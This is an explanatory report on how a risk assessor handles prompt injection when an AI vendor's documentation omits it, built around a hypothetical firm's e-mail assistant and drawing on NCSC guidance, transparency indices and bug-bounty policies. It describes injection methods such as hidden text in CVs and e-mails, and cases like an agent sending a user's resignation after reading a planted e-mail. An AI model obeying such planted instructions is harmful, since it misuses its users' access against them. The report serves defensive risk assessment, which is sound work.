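# Assessing the Risk of a Known Attack That an AI Vendor's Documentation Leaves Out

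## Prompt injection and the documents an assessor reads

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Security researchers named the attack in 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, ranks it as the top risk to such applications. Some companies still sell AI products whose documentation never mentions it. For those products, prompt injection is an undocumented attack class, meaning an attack that is publicly known but missing from the vendor's documentation. The risk assessor, who judges whether and on what terms an organisation may use the product, then has to assess the attack without guidance from that documentation.

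An imaginary firm of 400 people is considering an AI assistant for its staff that reads incoming e-mail and the firm's shared files, drafts replies, and can send them. The vendor's documents explain how it encrypts data and how long it keeps them, and they include an audit certificate, but they don't mention prompt injection. Firms commonly depend on their vendors for this kind of information. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, written for the US brokerage firms that FINRA regulates, observes that small firms typically deploy products whose vendors manage the security controls, and rely on those vendors to identify the risks. Microsoft, by contrast, warned in November 2025 that AI agents in Windows 11 are open to what it calls cross-prompt injection, according to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*.

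### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct attack, the attacker types into the system, for instance by arguing with a customer-service chatbot until it departs from its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that somebody else will later ask the model to process, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system.

For example, a recruiter's software might give a model an instruction to score each CV against the job's requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One applicant adds a line in white type on the white page, telling the model to recommend the candidate. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

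FINRA distinguishes prompt injection from the attacks that traditional security tries to keep out, because the attacker misuses the AI system's legitimate access to the firm's data rather than breaking in. The vendor's documents on encryption and retention therefore address a different problem. Encryption keeps data from people who lack the key, but the assistant must be able to read the data to work.

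For the firm of 400, the indirect attack is the one to worry about, because anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in front of the assistant. The text can be easy to miss. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, François Deruty of the security company Sekoia describes a line hidden between an e-mail's sign-off and the signature. OpenAI produced a case very close to the firm's when it tested Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write). eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that an automated attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox, and the agent, which was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this type. The test shows that an e-mail can do this to an agent with permission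 to send, but not how often that would happen.

### Why the NCSC thinks there may never be a complete fix

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* has become a natural starting point for an assessor. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published it in December 2025. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it.

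A model's prompt combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the incoming e-mail into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation. It has no separate mechanisms for executing instructions and storing data. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or put markers around the e-mail to label it as data. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither creates a boundary that the system enforces.

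David C then compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which many security staff take to be the same problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command in advance and leaves a blank for the visitor's text. The database treats anything in the blank as a value, however the attacker words it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy does not carry over to prompt injection because natural language has no grammar that would let a developer fix the structure first, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

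The last step concerns privileges. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the running example, the assistant can open the firm's shared files and write from an employee's account, but an outside sender cannot. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the organisation has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a cure. He judges the potential impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker could use the model's tools directly. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

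David C writes in most places that prompt injection *may* never have a full remedy, but in one place that the risk cannot be mitigated. The argument gives an assessor reason to accept only the first claim. The fact that a model only predicts tokens shows that its tendency to follow the developer's instructions is learned, and a learned tendency can be strong or weak.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, try to turn the argument into a theorem. They ask how well any test could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

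½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At the point where text enters the model they do overlap, because the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. So TV is below 1 and some error is unavoidable.

This proof is less decisive than it looks. Deeper in the model, where a word's representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. The unavoidable error may also be small, since with a TV of 0.98 only one mistake in a hundred would be unavoidable. The theorem's security property is also an odd fit for prompt injection. It requires the model's privileged actions to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how the attacker has encoded it, so a model that obeyed every planted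 instruction, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The absence of any enforced boundary in current models is a safer basis for the NCSC's case than this proof.

### Whether expert opinion moved in 2026

No expert body appears to have withdrawn the NCSC's view since. In May 2026 six agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, issued joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its first example of a weakness that agents inherit from language models is a phishing e-mail with a hidden prompt that leads an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies recommend filtering and checking inputs, but claim only that such controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads all of a firm's correspondence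 and can answer it is hard to reconcile with that advice.

The NCSC returned to the subject of agents in August 2026 with interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the advice warns organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice, so an assessor should check for it before citing the August text.

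Opinion outside government is similar, though some of those who voice it sell security products. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June. OpenAI has the opposite commercial interest, so its admission carries more weight. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said it expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Retraining helps, but persistent attackers still get through to hardened agents in some tests, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

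Pant and colleagues (2026) exclude from their theorem any system in which a mechanism outside the model decides what the model may do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels and markers inside the prompt do not make a hard security boundary, and it lists such external mechanisms among the promising directions. In the firm's case, a rule in ordinary software could prevent the assistant from sending anything to an address outside the company, whatever the model produced.

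*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even perfectly separating instructions from data would leave a gap, because false data can corrupt an action without containing any instruction. For example, an assistant might copy a wrong bank account number from an e-mail into a reply. Two products that use the same model can still differ greatly in what an attacker could achieve through them, depending on the software around the model. If a vendor's documents omit the attack, the vendor has probably told the firm little about that software's defences against it.

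### Attack classes, vulnerabilities and limitations

Writers on AI security use their terms loosely (David C himself calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability), but an assessor needs to distinguish them. An attack class, such as indirect prompt injection, is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness, whatever the product. A vulnerability is a specific flaw that breaks a security promise of one product, and customers expect the vendor to fix it. A security limitation is a weakness that the vendor cannot or will not remove, so the customer has to manage it.

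EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, became public in 2025. Deruty told Clubic that defences have adapted since then but that the principle behind EchoLeak remains valid. A vendor can close a vulnerability while the attack class persists. If the NCSC is right, some susceptibility to planted instructions is a security limitation of every product that passes outsiders' text to a current language model.

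The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, defines an attack vector as a means by which attackers try to exploit vulnerabilities. For the firm's assistant, the obvious vector is e-mail, and a shared file from outside the firm would be another.

### What the vendor's documents are for

An assessor may meet five kinds of document, and they have different authors and purposes.

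| Document | Who writes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Product documentation | The vendor | Explains how to set up, configure and use the product, including any limits on its use |
| System card | The developer of the model or product, sometimes a different company from the vendor | Reports the developer's tests and the risks it knows of |
| Trust page | The vendor's security or compliance staff | Collects certificates, audit summaries and answers to buyers' usual questions |
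| Disclosure policy | The vendor's security team | Sets out which security reports the vendor accepts from outsiders and how it handles them |
| Security advisory | Usually the vendor, at times a researcher or public agency | Gives public notice of a specific vulnerability, often with an identifier from the CVE catalogue of known flaws |

The firm in the example has product documentation and material from a trust page. If the vendor built its assistant on another company's model, that company's system card may cover prompt injection, which the vendor's documents leave out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI's card for its GPT-5.6 models gives separate results for attacks typed into a chat and for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Such results describe the model under its developer's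 test conditions, which did not include the permissions and filters of the vendor's assistant.

Security advisories leave a different gap because they cover specific vulnerabilities. A firm that followed them would hear of the next EchoLeak but might never read about the underlying limitation.

### The entry in the risk register

Assessors rate a risk twice, first without counting any safeguards (inherent risk) and then counting them (residual risk). In the example, the inherent risk is that a stranger's e-mail might cause the assistant to send confidential files out of the firm under an employee's name. The residual risk is what remains if, for instance, an employee must approve every message before it leaves. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC's August advice follows the same order. The advice is for an organisation to decide how much risk it will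 accept, find out which safeguards the model already has, and add its own where the consequences of failure would exceed that level.

The vendor's silence prevents the assessor from completing the middle of that sequence. The assessor can describe the inherent risk from public knowledge of the attack class and from the assistant's permissions. But the vendor may have built strong defences without documenting them, or built none, and the residual risk differs greatly between the two cases. The firm's risk register, its list of recognised risks with a rating and an owner for each, has no column for "the vendor did not say". Leaving the row out would treat the vendor's silence as evidence of safety, and copying in the NCSC's general warning would give the firm's managers no information about this product. The assessor therefore has to decide what to write in the register about an attack that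 the vendor does not mention.

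## What vendors disclose about prompt injection and what they omit

The firm of 400 is in a common position, because most of the best-known AI agents come with little public information about their safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records 45 facts about each of 30 agents, or 1,350 entries. Staufer, Feng and colleagues presented it at a conference in June 2026, but the entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025. Twelve of the agents are chat applications that can use tools, five operate a web browser, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

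Seven members of the AI Agent Index team filled in the entries from public material: documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and governance documents. Where they could, they opened accounts and looked at the product's interface, but they ran no tests. Each annotator took one set of facts and covered it for every agent, which helps keep the judgements consistent, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. According to the Index's *Further Details*, the project's summary of its method, 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so most of the entries have not been confirmed by the vendor.

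Eight of the 45 facts concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment), the types of risk the developer evaluated, the results of its internal safety tests, third-party testing, benchmark results, bug bounties and known incidents. The annotators found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Enterprise platforms had the largest share of missing entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

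Some of those gaps shouldn't count against the vendor. In 22 cases the missing item was a known incident, and the product may have had none. Without that column, 113 of 210 entries (54%) are still empty, so the overall result hardly changes.

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection, and nine had no documented guardrails. Platforms for building agents tend to offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection. Even a vendor that documents a defence may not disclose that attacks get past it.

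The Index favours large companies and popular products. To qualify, an agent needed heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined one of several industry groups or safety commitments. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller vendors may behave differently, and the firm's vendor may well be small. The team also worked mainly from documents in English and Mandarin and could not see what vendors show customers in private. The results describe what a buyer could have learned from public sources at the end of 2025, and some vendors may have tested far more than they published.

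### Recording a gap: "None found" and "None"

Assessors can borrow the Index's labels for missing information. "None found" means the annotators looked and found no public information. "None" means they confirmed that the item does not exist. "Not applicable" covers facts that are irrelevant to the product.

Suppose the firm's assessor is looking for a filter that checks incoming e-mail for planted instructions. If the vendor's manual states that the assistant has no such filter, the right spreadsheet entry is "None", and the firm knows that it must supply its own or do without. If the manual doesn't mention such a filter, the right entry is "None found", and the next step is to ask the vendor. An empty cell could mean either of these, or that the assessor didn't check.

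"None found" is only as reliable as the search behind it. The Index's annotators had to cite a source for every entry, and the team archived the linked web pages. During annotation, they also used "UNSURE" to mark information that might exist somewhere. An assessor should likewise list the search terms and the documents searched, with their dates or version numbers. The search terms matter because vendors use different names for the attack. Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection in its warning about Windows 11, and other documents may refer only to "untrusted content" or "malicious instructions".

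The paper's overview chart loses this distinction. "None" and "None found" are the same shade of grey, and the caption describes all the grey cells as entries for which the team could find no information. Anyone relying on the chart could not tell which vendors had confirmed an absence.

A filled-in entry can also mislead. Staufer and colleagues show 21 agents with "None found" for internal safety evaluations in one chart, but report in the text that 25 disclose no results. They don't reconcile the two numbers. One plausible explanation is that a few vendors mention an evaluation but don't publish what it found. An assessor could add their own marker for such cases, such as "mentioned, no results", because a sentence about "rigorous adversarial testing" on a trust page doesn't tell readers what the testing found.

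### Known incidents

Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. A February 2026 press release from the University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the number as five. It also reports 198 empty entries in the whole Index, while the conference paper reports 227. The paper is more recent and the better source to cite.

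Whichever number is right, it does not measure how candid the vendors were. In 2025, security researchers reported several prompt injection flaws in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. One could make the agent follow instructions planted on a malicious web page. Another could let a crafted link extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but the Index found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

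The incident listed for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is instead an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI to run their operation. The Index cites Anthropic's own announcement of it. The attackers were the agent's users, so they didn't need to hijack it from outside. An assessor who wants to know whether anyone has hijacked a product through its inputs therefore has to read the reports behind the entry. Staufer and colleagues say documented incidents are concentrated among browser agents, and two of the five had prompt injection flaws on record.

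### Why a card for the model does not cover the product

Few agents have their own system card. Staufer and colleagues name four that do in one passage (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but elsewhere they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their sample entry for Claude Code suggests why the counts differ. For the types of risk evaluated and for internal safety tests, it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run on.

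Most of the other agents depend on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a buyer can often find a card for the model underneath. Suppose the firm's vendor built its assistant on such a model, and the card reports that the model resisted most planted instructions. The vendor has since made several decisions that the model's developer did not test:

- what the model receives, for instance only the visible text of an e-mail, or also its hidden text and attachments;
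- which tools the model can use, such as searching the shared files or sending a message;
- what the assistant remembers, since an instruction planted on Monday could still be in its notes on Thursday;
- which actions wait for an employee's approval.

An agent's planning, tools, memory and policies can each make the product safer or more dangerous than the model's documentation suggests. Staufer and colleagues therefore argue that documentation covering only the model can give buyers false assurance. Their annotation rules excluded evaluations of a model alone.

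Customers then change the product again. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, so a customer can add a connection that neither the model's developer nor the vendor tested. Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let the customer choose the model, and a card for one model is of little use in assessing the product once the customer has switched to another. Even a card written for the agent itself describes the configuration its developer tested, which may differ from the customer's.

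HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records, is the system in the Index most similar to the firm's assistant. Like the firm's vendor, HubSpot holds compliance certifications and runs a trust centre. It uses PurpleLlama as a protective layer around the model and hired the security company PacketLabs to run a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had tried to plant instructions in the records the agent reads.

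By default, Breeze asks for a person's approval before it takes an action. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. A buyer would see the default in a demonstration, but a busy company's use of the product would be closer to the background workflow. Staufer and colleagues think Breeze's focus on internal databases and tools limits the harm it can do outside the company. The firm's assistant can send e-mail to anyone, so that limit doesn't apply to it.

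They describe the finished agent as a joint product of HubSpot and its business customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Responsibility for the agent's guardrails passes to the customer, who may not know it. A vendor can prevent that misunderstanding only by documenting which safeguards it has left to the customer.

### What model developers disclose about risks and safeguards

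Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI model developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is partly due to changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, explains that the team raised the bar for several indicators in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. But companies scored in earlier years also did worse, with OpenAI losing 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published.

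Ten of the indicators are about risks and safeguards. The five on risk cover whether the developer lists the risks it considered, whether it evaluated them before release and published the results at release, and whether it supplies the code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation. They also cover which outside bodies tested the model before release and which parties the developer contracted to evaluate its risks. The safeguard indicators cover whether the developer lists its safeguards, states which risks each one addresses, measures their effect, and gives enough detail for others to repeat that measurement. The last one concerns theft of the model.

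Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations but describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the work. Only some let third parties test a model before release. None of the 100 indicators mentions prompt injection, so a developer can score well overall without publishing anything about it. A buyer will probably find a statement that the developer tested the model, without enough detail to judge whether the test resembled the buyer's own use.

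Companies that sell to businesses are the most open group in Wan and colleagues' ranking, where IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs take the first three places. In the AI Agent Index, however, enterprise platforms have the emptiest safety entries. Both findings can be true because Wan and colleagues score a company mainly on its flagship model, while Staufer and colleagues annotate the agent that customers use. An assessor therefore can't assume that a company that is open about its model is also open about its product. For example, IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, is one of four agents in the AI Agent Index without a documented way to stop the agent while it runs.

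### Statements that name the limitation

Some vendors tell customers that prompt injection remains a problem. Microsoft did so in its warning about agents in Windows 11, and OpenAI has done so several times, in different places and for different readers.

The most candid disclosure is OpenAI's December 2025 post about the Atlas browser. OpenAI concedes that the problem may never be fully solved, calls it an open challenge it expects to work on for years, and writes that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. It lists places where an agent might encounter planted instructions, including e-mails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages. An agent that follows such instructions, it warns, might forward a sensitive e-mail, send money, or edit and delete files. One of its hypothetical cases closely resembles the firm's. A user asks the agent to summarise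 unread messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward tax documents to the attacker.

OpenAI's post advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires a login, to check each confirmation request before approving it, and to give narrow instructions rather than ones like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Narrow instructions are awkward for the firm, since an assistant that handles incoming mail is useful largely because employees don't have to specify each task.

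OpenAI writes that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before they send an e-mail. In its own test, described earlier, the agent sent a resignation letter, and the written account doesn't mention a confirmation request. A buyer can't tell from the account whether the safeguard was absent, failed, or was outside the test. The post also gives no figures for how often attacks succeeded before or after the new training. Developers who publish such figures usually put them in system cards.

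A buyer who searched for the product's name and the attack would find this post, but an employee who uses the browser might never see it. OpenAI's second approach is to put the warning inside the product. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The company says it uses the label because some features that use the network bring risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". In Codex, the label appears on the screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate. The developer can also restrict the agent to a list of approved websites on the same screen.

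People see the label when they are deciding whether to use a feature, which is rarely true of a blog post. But an assessor who only reads documents before a purchase may miss it and would need a trial account to see it. A missing label is also hard to interpret. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges that better security has made the risk low enough "for general use", and to update the list of labelled features over time. An unlabelled feature might never have carried the risk, or might carry a risk that OpenAI now considers acceptable for a typical customer. A firm whose assistant reads all its correspondence might judge differently. If the assessor relies on a label or its absence, the notes should include the date.

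The same announcement introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits or turns off features an attacker could use to extract data. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. The setting also affects agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. These limits apply regardless of the model's output. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026.

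OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode is the most precise of the company's statements because it explains what the safeguard does not do. The setting is designed to block the last stage of an attack, in which data leave the system. It does not keep planted instructions out of the material ChatGPT reads, so an instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file could still distort an answer. An assessor can conclude that the setting makes data theft harder but does not make a false summary or a wrong bank account number less likely.

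The firm would need to use its own judgement on two points in the announcement. First, OpenAI wrote in February that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and that it is for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. That test depends on how attractive the target is, whereas the NCSC's considers what an attacker could do with the system's tools, so by the NCSC's test an ordinary firm with a powerful assistant also has reason for concern. Second, administrators of an organisation's account can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. If an administrator left an e-mail app's send function available, an attacker could presumably use it to send data out, which the setting was meant to prevent.

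The safeguards listed in the Index's entry for Claude Code include training the model to refuse malicious instructions, classifiers that scan untrusted content for likely injections, and confirmation before risky actions. By default, the agent can only read, and it must ask before it edits a file or runs a command. For these safeguards, the entry links to a help page about using Claude in the Chrome browser and to Claude Code's own security documentation. A safeguard in a vendor's browser product may not exist in its coding product, so an assessor should trace each claim to a page about the product the firm would buy. The entry does not record what Anthropic concedes about the limits of these defences, so a buyer would have to look for that on Anthropic's own pages.

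### What a usable disclosure contains

To be useful, a disclosure has to connect prompt injection to the product's features and settings. A warning that "AI can be vulnerable to prompt injection" doesn't help the firm decide about this product. The right-hand column below shows what the vendor of the firm's assistant might write, with invented details and figures.

| Element | What the buyer needs to know | Example for the e-mail assistant |
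|---|---|---|
| Affected features | Which features give outsiders' text to the model, and which can then act | Summaries and drafts use incoming e-mail and shared files. Automatic sending can act on them. |
| Conditions | What an attacker needs, and what has to happen inside the firm | Anyone who can e-mail an employee can try. The attack can begin when the assistant reads the message, even if the employee never opens it. |
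| Possible harm | The worst outcome under the product's permissions | The assistant could send any file the employee can open to an outside address, under the employee's name. |
| Test results | The version, the number and type of attempts, whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defences, and the share that succeeded | In version 4.2, 11 of 500 planted e-mails caused an unauthorised message. The testers revised their attacks after each failure. |
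| Safeguards | What each one protects against, whether it is on by default, and whether it works outside the model | A filter scans incoming mail (on by default). A rule in ordinary software blocks outside recipients (off by default). |
| Left to the customer | The settings, supervision and limits on use that the vendor expects the customer to provide | Turn on the recipient rule, require approval for attachments, and check the log of sent messages. |

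The row on safeguards has to link each safeguard to a particular harm, as model developers must do to satisfy Wan and colleagues' indicators. In the example, the recipient rule would stop a file from leaving the firm but would not prevent a false summary. If a vendor listed only "filtering, monitoring and access controls", the buyer would have to guess which of the two problems the vendor had addressed.

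Test results need a version number because vendors retrain and replace models. They also need a description of the attempts. A result of 11 in 500 means little if the testers tried one well-known trick 500 times, and much more if they kept changing the attack until something worked.

Vendors might object that disclosing all this would help attackers. The objection has some merit for a filter's detailed rules, which an attacker could study and avoid, but much less for the rest of the table. An attacker can discover that an e-mail assistant reads e-mail without the vendor's documentation, and a vendor can report how many attempts succeeded without publishing any of them. OpenAI published the resignation case itself to help users and researchers understand the attack.

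Vendors have the most reason to leave the last row vague, because it transfers work to the customer and may put some customers off. It is also the hardest row for the firm to fill in by itself. An assessor can infer the affected features from a demonstration and the possible harm from the permissions, but can't know without the vendor's help that the vendor designed the product assuming someone would read every message before it was sent.

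OpenAI discloses much of what the table lists for its own products, but in separate places. The Atlas post describes conditions and harms, the labels mark affected features, the help page gives the limits of one safeguard, and the system cards report test results. These sources have different dates and don't all cover the same products, so an assessor who combines them has to check that each part still applies to the version on offer.

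## How vendors decide whether a reported attack is a vulnerability

Vendors learn about many weaknesses in their products from outside researchers, and whether customers hear about a weakness depends largely on what the vendor does with the report. Suppose a researcher testing the firm's e-mail assistant finds that a planted message makes the assistant forward a file to a stranger, and she reports this to the vendor. Her report can have any of the outcomes below, of which only an advisory reliably leaves a public record.

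| How the report ends | What has happened | What a customer can find |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | The researcher finds no address or form for security reports | Nothing, unless she publishes the attack herself |
| Out of scope | The vendor's disclosure policy excludes attacks on its AI features | The policy, if it is public |
| "Expected behaviour" | The vendor examines the report and decides that the product works as designed | Usually only the researcher's account |
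| Fixed without notice | The vendor changes the product and does not announce why | Perhaps a line in the release notes |
| Security advisory | The vendor or another body publishes the flaw | The affected versions, the severity and usually the remedy |

### What 264 vendors tell researchers

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the rules that AI vendors publish for reported attacks. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the large bug bounty platforms (a bug bounty is a payment for a valid report), the text files in which many websites give a security contact, and the wider web, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 documents, some with just a contact address and a few lines of text.

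The researcher would have nowhere to send her report at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). About a quarter of those 96 have a trust page or some other security statement, so a trust page doesn't show that a vendor takes reports from outsiders. About 40% of all vendors pay for valid reports, and 16% accept them without payment. The remaining 21 vendors offer only a contact.

Just 48 vendors (18%) mention AI risks in these documents. Piao and colleagues sort the whole sample into three profiles:

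- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain in some detail which AI flaws they want to hear about. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, mostly add AI products or attack names to an existing list. The other eight, OpenAI and GitHub among them, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a policy or a contact but haven't updated it to cover AI. In 49 cases a bounty platform hosts the policy and offers a category for AI flaws on its form, so a researcher can file the report without knowing whether the vendor will count it.
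- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** These are the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary.

The proactive vendors and the seven refusals add up to 53 companies that mention AI, not 48, but the discrepancy is too small to change the overall pattern.

Most of the vendors are fairly prominent, because Gartner's lists cover the main AI products. Piao and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for small vendors that build on somebody else's model. Their preliminary look at such vendors suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws. The firm's vendor may well be one of these small companies. Policies also change quickly. More than 15 companies revised their AI rules between January and August 2025, when the data end, so an assessor should read the vendor's current policy and note its date.

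### Which reports count

Vendors that mention prompt injection usually treat it as in scope. Piao and colleagues found 14 explicit mentions, and in ten of them the attack was in scope. Jailbreaking, in which someone (usually the user) gets a model to break its own rules, was in scope in three of 11 mentions. But ten in-scope mentions of prompt injection among 264 vendors are very few, and a vendor that writes about prompt injection is probably more willing than most to receive reports of it.

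Policies more often cover a flaw when they define it by its result. All nine mentions of improper access to data were in scope, as were all eight mentions of authorisation (what a user or program may do). The researcher would therefore do better to report that an outsider can obtain an employee's files than that the assistant is open to prompt injection, although both descriptions fit the same test.

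Of the vendors that reject reports about AI, eight want to see a measurable effect on security, and seven regard the reported behaviour as normal for a language model. Five exclude results that a tester cannot reproduce consistently, a condition that is hard to meet because the software's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Four accept the risk because they consider it low, which GitHub describes as a trade-off between security and usability. Two, including OpenAI, say they cannot fix the problem directly.

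Google says it rejects jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because full mitigation "may be completely infeasible". The first reason doesn't apply to a planted e-mail, where the attacker and the victim are different people. The second does apply if the NCSC is right about prompt injection. The difficulty of full mitigation is a good reason not to pay for each new example, but customers who have to manage the weakness still need to know about it.

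A report can also get lost between companies when a vendor builds its assistant on another company's model, because the vendor may regard the model following instructions in planted text as the model developer's problem. In its rules for the Copilot assistant, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI considered model security issues a poor fit for a bounty programme because they are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. A researcher who followed both companies' rules could therefore end up sending the report to an unpaid feedback channel. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they depend on, so that researchers know where to send them.

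Finding the right channel for a report can take weeks, as Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* shows. Tenable, a security company, asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025 and again on 15 July. GitHub replied that it required reports to go through the HackerOne platform, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that GitHub had made the product's code public, with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, and it submitted the finding there. The vendor eventually concluded that this was not a security issue, because a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it.

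Workspace Trust prompts developers to say whether they trust a folder of code before the editor enables all its functions, so the vendor's answer leaves the decision to the customer. That may be reasonable, but a customer who saw only "not a security issue" would not learn that it relies on its own developers to guard against the attack.

### Silence towards researchers and silence towards customers

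A vendor writes its disclosure policy for researchers and its product documentation for customers, and it can be open with one group but not the other. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is one of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample whose policies don't mention AI. Yet it has patched a flaw that let prompt injection run an attacker's code, and it published an advisory about the flaw. Piao and colleagues caution that such a vendor may still accept AI reports under its general terms.

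OpenAI, by contrast, excluded model security issues from its bounty programme while warning users of its Atlas browser about planted instructions. An assessor who had read only the bounty rules might have concluded that OpenAI denied the problem.

A bounty programme doesn't show customers what researchers have found. Ten vendors in the sample run private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can see. Even in a public programme, the vendor decides separately whether to pay for a report and whether to publish the flaw, so it could pay the researcher, repair the assistant and leave its documentation unchanged. A well-funded programme gives the firm reason to think that the vendor hears about flaws, but it doesn't replace the missing page on prompt injection.

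### The Copilot dispute of January 2026

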